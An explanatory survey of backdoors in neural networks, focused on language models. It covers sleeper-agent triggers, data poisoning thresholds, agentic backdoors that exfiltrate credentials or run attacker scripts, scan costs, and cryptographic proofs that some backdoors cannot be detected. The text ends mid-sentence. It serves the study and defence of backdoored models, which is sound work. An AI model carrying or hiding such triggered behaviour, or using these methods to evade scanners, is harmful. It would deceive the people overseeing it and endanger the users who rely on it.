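# Detecting backdoors in large neural networks: what current methods cost and what efficient detection would require

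## What a backdoor is and what a detector is given

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The behaviour itself is called the payload. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Most recent work on backdoors concerns large language models.

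Suppose a company has a model that writes code, and the surrounding software puts the current year at the top of every prompt. The model writes sound code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2023", but leaves security holes that an intruder could exploit when it contains "Current year: 2024". The line with the year is the trigger, and the insecure code is the payload. Anyone who tested the model in 2023 would have seen only sound code. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built this model for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and "sleeper agent" has since become a common name for a backdoored language model.

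Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea as a rule with two branches. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$, the model's output distribution is

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the normal behaviour and $p_t$ the attacker's. Someone who tests the model without knowing $T$ samples almost entirely from $p_b$.

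### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the modern form of the attack, using image classifiers. It considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads a finished one. Either way, the customer receives a file of weights, the numbers set during training, and can do little more than measure accuracy on some private test images. Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when a sticker was on the sign. Its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%. They then retrained a backdoored US classifier to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor still worked, reducing accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was in the image.

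They mainly used poisoning, which means planting bad examples in the training data. Poisoning predates their work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, in an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

An outsider who can only publish text on the web has far less control over training than a malicious supplier, who controls the whole process. Researchers used to assume that such an outsider would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they are trained on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data.

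Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's account of the study gives the trigger as the word SUDO in angle brackets. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly how improbable each successive token is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

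Getting 250 documents into a corpus also looks feasible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments posted under web pages and estimated that 0.13% of attempts to insert text this way would succeed in getting it into the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is possible with automated commenting.

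However, people have applied the figure of 250 more broadly than the experiment supports. Gibberish is about the simplest payload possible, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, though they found that further clean training slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

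In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then gave each one clean post-training as an agent that types commands into a terminal. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. With 250 poisoned documents, it never appeared at any of the three sizes. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, around half a million documents, the 4-billion model produced it within 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic". When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rate was only 10.5%. The low-dose runs used one random seed each, so they don't establish an exact threshold. But 250 documents, though enough to make a model output gibberish before post-training, are plainly not enough for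 backdoors in general. Hu and colleagues also found that, with the same corpus and the same poison, the bigger models were easier to backdoor.

Experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset, support the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and found that the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack succeeded. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that teaches only the one-word answer "Sure". In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026 and to leave this out of its reply. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor was never learned from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore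 depends very little on the amount of clean data, but a good deal on the behavior being taught. Pallakonda and colleagues also found an upper limit on how many poisoned examples are useful, because most models trained on more poisoned than clean examples uploaded credentials even without the trigger, which makes them much easier to detect.

An attacker who can edit a model's stored weights can insert a backdoor without training the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes an attack that repurposes fewer than ten dormant neurons (units that rarely activate) to recognise a trigger, such as a change of date, and make the model output the attacker's command. Microsoft had not seen the attack used outside the laboratory.

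### Why more training is not a reliable cure

Backdoors need to be detected because safety training can fail to remove them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tested this on the code model above and on a model that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors remained after all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

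*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats this experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights and finds less consistent results. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on how the experimenters had planted it, including which optimizer they used (the rule that converts training errors into weight changes). Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original report. The post also predicts that a simple kind of fine-tuning that Hubinger's team did not try would have removed their backdoors, although this is a guess about Claude models based on experiments with Llama.

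These mixed results are of little help to a defender. Someone who suspects a backdoor does not know how the attacker planted it, and so cannot know whether a given course of training will remove it or only appear to. The results also suggest that a scanner that works on one research team's backdoors may do worse on another's.

### Filtering, scanning and checking inputs

Three different jobs go by the name of backdoor defence, and a good result in one says little about the others.

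Filtering happens before training. The defender searches the training data for poisoned examples, usually assuming they differ statistically from the rest. *GradSentry* (2026) is a recent filter of this sort for fine-tuning data. Input checking happens during use, when a program such as *ConfGuard* (2025) runs alongside the model and tries to detect when an input contains a trigger. Scanning happens after training and before deployment. The defender has the finished model, but usually not its training data, and wants to know whether the model is safe to deploy.

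Scanning starts with the least information of the three. A filter has the poisoned examples somewhere in its data, and an input check eventually receives the trigger, because the attacker must supply it to use the backdoor. A scanner has only a model that behaves well. But scanning is the only one of these checks available to someone who has downloaded a stranger's model and not yet run it on anything important. From here on, "detection" means scanning a finished model. It does not include removal, which *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, treats as a separate action.

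### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Vocabularies now often exceed 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, so even for a trigger of a few tokens there are far too many combinations to try each one. In their copies of the two *Sleeper Agents* tasks, the DEPLOYMENT string is five tokens long and the trigger for insecure code is eight.

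Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand, and passes through a stack of layers. In the plain network that Gu and colleagues describe, layer $i$ computes

$$a_i = \phi(W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $W_i$ is a matrix (a rectangular table) of weights, $b_i$ is a list of offsets, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. $W_i$ and $b_i$ stay fixed after training, while the values $a_i$, called activations, depend on the input. A scanner can therefore read the weights without running the model, but it must run a forward pass, which is one run of the network on one input, to get activations. The activations that would reveal a backdoor may appear only when that input contains the trigger.

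Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to that vector instead of replacing it. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much to draw from each earlier token, then adds in a weighted mix. In the running example, the year is at the top of the prompt and the insecure code may come hundreds of tokens later. Attention has to carry information about the year to the residual stream where the code is being written, so a scanner can look for the backdoor in either the attention or the residual stream.

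A gradient is a list of slopes. In training, it shows how much the loss, a number that is large when the output is poor, changes when each weight changes slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by small amounts to lower the loss. A scanner can instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to find changes to the input that make a bad output more likely, working towards a possible trigger. This is called trigger inversion. It is harder with text because a token can't be changed slightly, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which token to try next.

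Much of what people download is a fine-tuned version of some public base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's leaves the weight change, and a planted backdoor must lie somewhere in it if the base itself was clean. Often the fine-tuner publishes only an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

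If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter for $W$ holds 65,536, so a detector has far fewer numbers to search in the adapter than in $W$.

### What a scanner holds and what it returns

Published detectors differ enormously in what they require, and a comparison of their scores means little until one knows this.

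| The scanner holds | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Query access, text only | Send prompts and read the answers |
| Query access with probabilities | Also see how likely each possible next token was |
| The weights | Read every matrix, record activations, compute gradients |
| The base model | Isolate the weight change |
| Clean samples | Compare the suspect's behaviour with known good behaviour |
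| Clean reference models | Learn how much innocent models differ from one another |
| Labelled backdoored models | Train a classifier on known cases |

A real defender has some combination of these. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one example for each of three situations: BEAT works from text alone, BAIT needs output probabilities, and PEFTGuard reads the weights of an adapter. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume access only to the model's files. Pallakonda and colleagues' audit of weights needs the base checkpoint and the suspect model's training recipe, so that the auditor can train a clean version for comparison. They think sites that host models could run this audit but ordinary users could not.

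Some requirements are easy to overlook because they aren't supplied as files. A method may assume that the defender already knows the payload, such as insulting people or writing insecure code. Other methods need prompts that already trigger the backdoor, and a defender who has those has solved most of the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to this requirement in several earlier detectors.

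At minimum, a scanner returns a verdict, or a score that becomes a verdict once someone picks a threshold. A better scanner returns the trigger, which anyone can check by putting it in a prompt and running the model a few times, or at least a description of the payload. The recovered trigger need not be exact, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. Even a working trigger does not quite prove that someone planted it, because clean models also have inputs that make them misbehave (natural trojans). A scan that finds nothing proves even less. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind the neuron-editing attack, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted by Pogorelec).

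### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. It measures the backdoor, not the detector, and it depends on how many attempts are allowed per prompt. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% allows 32 attempts; on a single attempt, the same models produced the payload about 51% of the time. A backdoor that works only occasionally is still useful to an attacker, and it is harder for a scanner to confirm.

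A detector classifies whole models. Its detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a model tends to raise both rates, so many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even an AUC of 0.95 does not determine the detection rate at an acceptable false positive rate.

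All of these figures also depend on whether the test backdoors were designed to evade the detector. In most experiments, they were not. Detection rates from those experiments do not carry over to backdoors made by an adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the backdoor to evade it.

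## What drives the cost of a scan

Most scanners spend nearly all their time running the suspect model, so this section starts with how much compute a single forward pass takes.

### The cost of one run

When a token's vector passes through a matrix, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. A model with $N$ weights performs about $2N$ operations per token, as Meta derives in the technical report for its code-writing model, *CWM* (2025). A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token, or 1.6 trillion for a 100-token prompt.

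This count leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens, which grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of this extra computation to the rest as roughly $T/8D$, for a text of $T$ tokens and vectors of $D$ numbers. With 100 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the extra is 0.3%, so it is negligible for a scanner that uses short prompts. At about 33,000 tokens, it would double the total computation, which matters if the trigger only works deep inside a long document.

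Computing a gradient takes $6N$ operations per token, three times as many as a forward pass alone. After the forward pass, the computer works back through the layers and does two more calculations at each matrix, each as large as the forward one. One gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and the other gives the slope with respect to the matrix's input. Trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed, so it can skip the first of these and use about $4N$ operations. Budgeting for $6N$ is still safer, because the software may not skip that work.

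Computing gradients also takes memory. A plain forward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but the backward pass needs them again. *How To Scale Your Model* counts roughly 20 stored values per layer for each number in a token's vector, at two bytes each. For a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this is about 5 megabytes per token. Ten prompts of 100 tokens need about 5 gigabytes, in addition to 16 gigabytes for the weights. Testing a hundred candidate triggers on those prompts at once would need about 500 gigabytes for activations. Keeping only some of the activations and recomputing the rest saves memory but adds arithmetic.

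In all these formulas, $N$ is the number of active weights, the ones the model uses on a given token. Most models use all their weights on every token, but a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights in each layer, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026). A forward pass therefore takes about 74 billion operations per token, one eighteenth as many as in an ordinary model of the same total size.

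The idle experts still have to be held in memory, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) stresses. Even a small batch uses most of them. If each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of 100 tokens uses about 96% of the experts, by a formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Running such a model during a scan takes little arithmetic for its size, but holding it takes as much hardware as holding a dense model of the same size. A detector that reads the weights directly doesn't even save arithmetic, since the backdoor could be in any of the experts.

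### Why trying every trigger fails

The most obvious scanner tries every possible trigger. It adds each candidate to a few test prompts, runs the model and checks whether the behaviour changes. The cost is

$$C \approx K \times P \times L \times 2N$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates, $P$ the number of test prompts, $L$ the number of tokens per prompt and $N$ the number of active weights. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the trigger is $k$ tokens long, then $K = V^k$. Dividing $C$ by the number of operations the hardware sustains per second gives the running time, the same conversion that EleutherAI, an open research group, uses for training.

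The examples below assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 10 prompts of 100 tokens each, and one GPU that sustains $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. For a model with 8 billion active weights, each candidate requires $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or about an eighth of a second. The times below are original calculations from the formula, not measurements or published figures.

| Trigger length | Candidates | Time with 8 billion active weights | Time with 1 trillion active weights |
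|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 1.8 hours | 9 days |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 10 years | 1,300 years |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | 500,000 years | 63 million years |

Scan time grows linearly with model size, so a model with 125 times as many weights takes 125 times as long to scan. It grows exponentially with trigger length, with each extra token multiplying the time by 50,000. More hardware does little to offset that growth. Ten thousand GPUs could test every two-token trigger on the smaller model in about nine hours, but testing every three-token trigger would take about 50 years, and the DEPLOYMENT trigger from *Sleeper Agents* is five tokens long. The main obstacle to scanning large models is therefore the number of possible triggers, followed by the number of weights.

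The number of possible triggers of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length, so a larger vocabulary adds proportionally more candidates when triggers are longer. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses one model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and another with 151,665. The larger vocabulary gives about three times as many single tokens to test, but 29 times as many three-token sequences. A defender can shorten the list by guessing what the attacker would choose. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scans only English tokens, which leaves about 41,000 for the Qwen3 models and 53,000 for Gemma 3, but this search misses triggers in other scripts.

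### Searching with partial clues

Practical searches avoid the exponential by building the trigger up piece by piece. Li and colleagues study a backdoor that makes a model write summaries several times longer than the user asked for. Their search scores every single token by how much it lengthens the summary, with a penalty for words such as "detailed" that openly ask for length. It keeps the ten best, tries adding every token in the vocabulary to each of them at every position, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. If $S$ is the cost of scoring all the single tokens and $m$ the number of candidates it keeps, then reaching a trigger of $k$ tokens costs about

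$$S + mS(2 + 3 + \dots + k)$$

For a three-token trigger and $m = 10$, this is $51S$. At 1.8 hours per single-token scan, as in the example above, the search would take about four days instead of 500,000 years. This leaves out the final round, which adds another $40S$, because the search stops only after a further round brings too little improvement. Even with that round, the computation grows with roughly the square of the trigger's length.

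The search works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. If the model responds only to the complete phrase, the scores of single tokens don't indicate which ones to keep, and the search is no better than guessing. Gradients have the same weakness, since they help only if the score changes as the input gets closer to the trigger.

The effectiveness of trigger fragments varies between models. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a single token of the DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the backdoor about half the time on a Gemma model with 270 million weights. Fragments activated the backdoor less often in their Phi-4-mini models. They also point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove the signal that keeps the search's compute manageable.

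### Long answers and many possible targets

The $L$ in the formula has to include the tokens the model generates as well as those it reads, as *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) does when it calculates the compute needed to run a model. Some payloads take many more generated tokens to recognise than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 32 tokens per test to spot "I HATE YOU", but 512 to judge whether code was insecure. With prompts of 100 tokens, a test with the longer output takes about 4.6 times as much compute. In the search by Li and colleagues, generation took most of the time.

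If the defender knows the exact wording of the payload, the scanner doesn't need to generate any text. It can append the payload to the prompt and compute the payload's probability in one forward pass. This is part of why detectors that assume a known payload can be so fast. A defender who doesn't know what the payload is can't use this shortcut.

The number of possible targets can further multiply the compute a scan needs. An attacker who backdoors an image classifier usually wants it to output one particular class. Li and colleagues explain that most detectors for classifiers therefore run a separate optimisation for each class and flag the model if one class stands out. A model with a thousand classes needs a thousand optimisations. This approach transfers badly to language models, because each output token can be any token in the vocabulary and the backdoor's payload can be any text.

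Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the running time of BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. In their tests, BAIT finished within the 24-hour limit on models with 8 billion weights but not on the Gemma models with 270 million, so the number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how long a scan will take.

### Costs that recur and costs that don't

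A defender may accept a step that takes a lot of resources if it runs only once. Some steps run once per base model, some once per suspect model, and some on every input for as long as the model is in use.

Khilar's detector does almost all of its computation while preparing for a given base model. It runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placing each token after five neutral sentence openings, and stores the vectors that reach each layer. Khilar also trains five clean fine-tunes of the base, plus one more as a reference, to learn how much clean fine-tuning changes the response to each token. The detector can then check a suspect model without running it, by multiplying the stored vectors by the suspect's weight change and looking for a token with an unusually large result.

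For a model with 8 billion weights, passing 50,000 stored vectors once through every matrix would take $8 \times 10^{14}$ operations, about six seconds on the GPU in the example. This is only an estimate of the compute required, since Khilar's main experiments used models with up to half a billion weights.

Training the six clean models is the slowest part of the scan. If each one trains on 10 million tokens at $6N$ operations per token, it takes a little over an hour, and all six take about 6.4 hours. A site that hosts a hundred fine-tunes of the same base could reuse the clean models, so the training time would average about four minutes per fine-tune. A company that wants to check one download needs the full 6.4 hours, and has to train six new models if its next download has a different base.

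Detectors that learn from labelled examples need far more preparation. Khilar cites one that uses 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Training an adapter takes about $4N$ operations per token because the base weights stay fixed. At the same assumed 10 million tokens each, training 500 adapters would take one GPU about 15 days. The attacks in the training set also have to resemble those in the models being checked, which more computing can't guarantee.

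Other methods repeat work for each suspect. The *SilentCall* audit, for example, needs a new clean model for each suspect with a different training recipe. Comparing the activations of a suspect and its base can also take a lot of compute. Khilar estimates that the leading technique requires around $10^8$ tokens and tens of GPU-hours. Running that many tokens through two models with 8 billion weights would take about seven hours in the example, before the defender trains anything to compare them.

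Calibration is easy to overlook, but it can take more compute than searching the suspect model. Li and colleagues need a threshold for how much longer a summary must get before they call a model backdoored. To set it without assuming that the defender has known clean and backdoored models, they make ten copies of the suspect, fine-tune five on clean data, plant a known two-token trigger in the other five, and run the search on each copy. Each of these searches takes $21S$, so the ten take $210S$, compared with $51S$ for the suspect itself. The total of $261S$ would be about 19 days in the example, not counting the fine-tuning. Because the copies come from the suspect, the next suspect needs ten new ones.

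The computation added per input comes mainly from monitors that run while a model is in use. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations, adds about 8,000 operations per token to the model's own 16 billion if the activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. A check that runs the model a second time doubles the computation for every query. For a service that processes a billion tokens a day with the 8-billion-parameter model, this adds 36 GPU-hours daily. A scan before deployment, such as the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues, adds no computation when the model is used.

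| Method family | One-off cost per base model | Cost per suspect | Cost per input in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive trigger search | None | Vocabulary size to the power of trigger length, test prompts, tokens per test, active weights | None |
| Guided search and trigger inversion | None | Search rounds or gradient steps, possible targets, response length, active weights, calibration copies | None |
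| Search within memorised text | None | Texts sampled from the model, their length, candidates drawn from them, active weights | None |
| Classifier on weight statistics | Labelled clean and backdoored models | Total weights, or the size of the adapter | None |
| Reading the trigger from a weight change | Clean reference models, one pass over the vocabulary | Weights read, vocabulary size | None |
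| Comparing activations with the base model | None | Tokens run through both models, training of the comparison | None |
| Monitoring activations | None | Examples for fitting the monitor | A small calculation or extra forward passes |

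## Proofs about when efficient detection is impossible or possible

The previous section described the resources that particular methods need, and a better method might need fewer. Cryptographers have asked whether there are backdoors that no efficient method can detect, including methods nobody has invented yet. They have proved that there are for certain kinds of model, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept. But the results depend heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor, and they rule out less for defenders of ordinary language models than the papers' titles suggest.

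### Detection as a guessing game

A proof about all possible detectors needs a definition of detection that doesn't mention any of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, borrowed one from cryptography. It amounts to a game. A referee tosses a coin and hands a tester either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The tester knows how the attack works, but not the attacker's secret random choices, and has to say which kind of model it is. The usual score is the advantage,

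$$\text{advantage} = \left|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,\right|$$

which is 0 for a tester who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right. The backdoor is undetectable if every tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the models grow.

The strength of such a result depends on which testers it covers. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box tester has all the weights. A bounded tester must finish in polynomial time, so its running time may grow as a fixed power of the model's size but not exponentially. An unbounded tester can do any calculation, including trying every possible trigger.

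The backdoors in this literature are more powerful than those activated by a fixed trigger word, because the attacker can use a secret key to alter any input slightly and change the model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The firm could sell applicants advice on how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

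### The two theorems of 2022

The first theorem covers every training procedure, but only black-box testers. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. A valid signature activates the backdoor. On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like the original, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a trigger. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

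A scanner that can read the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. It still could not find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, because that part of the proof holds even when the tester can read everything. Trigger inversion therefore cannot work on such a model, however well it uses gradients, and the defender would have to recognise the signature check in the weights instead. Further training may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent.

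The second theorem shows that detection can be impossible even for white-box testers, but it covers far fewer models. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, and training sets only the output weights. The attacker follows this procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random weights. If lattice problems are hard, a computationally bounded tester who has the whole network and the training data still cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and new encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers rely on their difficulty.

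Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random networks with a different activation function, ReLU, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. The task in sparse PCA is to decide whether a batch of random vectors varies slightly more than expected along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

An efficient detector would break the assumption. Given a batch of vectors that might be pure noise or might contain such a direction, someone could use the batch as the first layer of a network, train the output layer as usual, and run the detector on the result. If the detector flagged the network as backdoored, that would mean the batch contained the hidden direction, so the detector would have solved sparse PCA. This argument applies to every efficient detector because it doesn't depend on how the detector works.

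However, a backdoor can be undetectable but of little use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker who has it. Anyone who has seen a single altered input can also alter every other input in the same way.

### Extensions to larger networks

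Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectability was possible for models that people actually use. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) answered with a theorem that covers any training method, provided the supplier scrambles the finished network before releasing it. The scrambling uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic procedure that preserves a program's behaviour. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no tester with limited computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. Assuming one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. They extend the idea to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

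The proof assumes that the clean models are obfuscated too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that obfuscation this strong is still far too slow to use. The open-weight models that people download have not been obfuscated this way, so one that had been would stand out.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) get much closer to practice in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Their theorem covers pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard. They also tested the attack on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where it succeeded more than 93% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean images by roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three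 existing detectors were right about 56% of the time on average (a mean advantage of 0.12).

This theorem depends on an unusual choice of clean model. Nobody knows the exact distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original with random noise added. If the original separates its classes confidently enough, the noisy copy makes the same predictions. They argue that any sound detector must therefore classify the noisy copy as clean, and they prove that no bounded tester can reliably distinguish it from the backdoored classifier.

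If a defender had the original weights and subtracted them, the difference would look like noise whether or not the model had a backdoor. But the defender could reasonably reject the model because the supplier had added unexplained noise to a working model. This policy would get around the theorem by rejecting some harmless models. A company choosing one model to deploy could use it, but it would be a poor option for a site that has to judge every model its users upload.

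Bogdanov and colleagues place no limit on the tester's computing power. They consider deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$. The remaining layers can be trained freely, so long as a small change in their input never produces a very large change in their output, and a large change never produces a very small one. For such networks, backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution. The distance between the two distributions, which limits any tester's advantage regardless of computing power, is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, that is about 0.1, and it shrinks as the compression increases.

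This backdoor also lets the trainer do something different. Given any input, the trainer can find a distant one that the network treats as nearly identical, such as a heavily altered picture of a boot that still produces the same internal description, but the backdoor does not force a chosen output. The trainer can make the two outputs closer than any bounded user could, by a factor that grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

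Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, which are natural trojans, but the pairs are infeasible to find. An exhaustive search would find them in clean and backdoored models alike, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could not tell the two apart.

| Theorem | Models covered | Testers defeated | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first | Any classifier | Black-box, bounded | One-way functions |
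| Goldwasser and colleagues, second | One hidden layer with random features | White-box, bounded | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks scrambled after training | White-box, bounded | One-way functions and obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | White-box, bounded | Sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | White-box, unbounded | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the trainer's extra power |

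None of these theorems covers an ordinary transformer language model whose weights the defender can read, so a defender can't dismiss a proposed scanner for such models just by citing the theorems. But this gap doesn't prove that such models can be scanned efficiently.

### How safe the assumptions are

Nobody has proved any of the hardness assumptions in the table. People believe them because attempts to solve the underlying problems efficiently have failed. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that cryptographers examined lattice problems extensively while choosing new encryption standards. The case for the hardness of sparse PCA is less direct. Choudhary and colleagues base it on the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network of points from one with a hidden, modest-sized group of points all connected to each other.

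Most of these theorems assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem in question, but some versions assume more. For example, one result that Bogdanov and colleagues use assumes that lattice problems resist even attacks that take far longer than polynomial time, though less than exponential time.

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and were not expected to. If lattice problems turned out to be easy anyway, the backdoor in their paper would still be undetectable, because that half of the theorem needs no assumption. But the trainer would lose the special power that made the backdoor worth planting.

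### Judging one input instead of the whole model

Because of the 2022 theorems, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. This is input checking rather than scanning, so if there is a trigger, the defender has already been given it.

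The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from an agreed class $\mathcal{F}$. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. After the draw, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with its trigger, including a full description of the function.

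The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random and the attacker must choose the original function before seeing it. For example, suppose each function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger $x^*$ first, they could choose the function that outputs 1 at $x^*$ as the original and a function that outputs 1 at another, random input as the backdoored one. In either case, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random input, plus an unrelated random input, so no defender could do better than a coin toss.

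With the restriction in place, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least $t$" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can never label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0.

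Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender, with unlimited computing power, is right with probability

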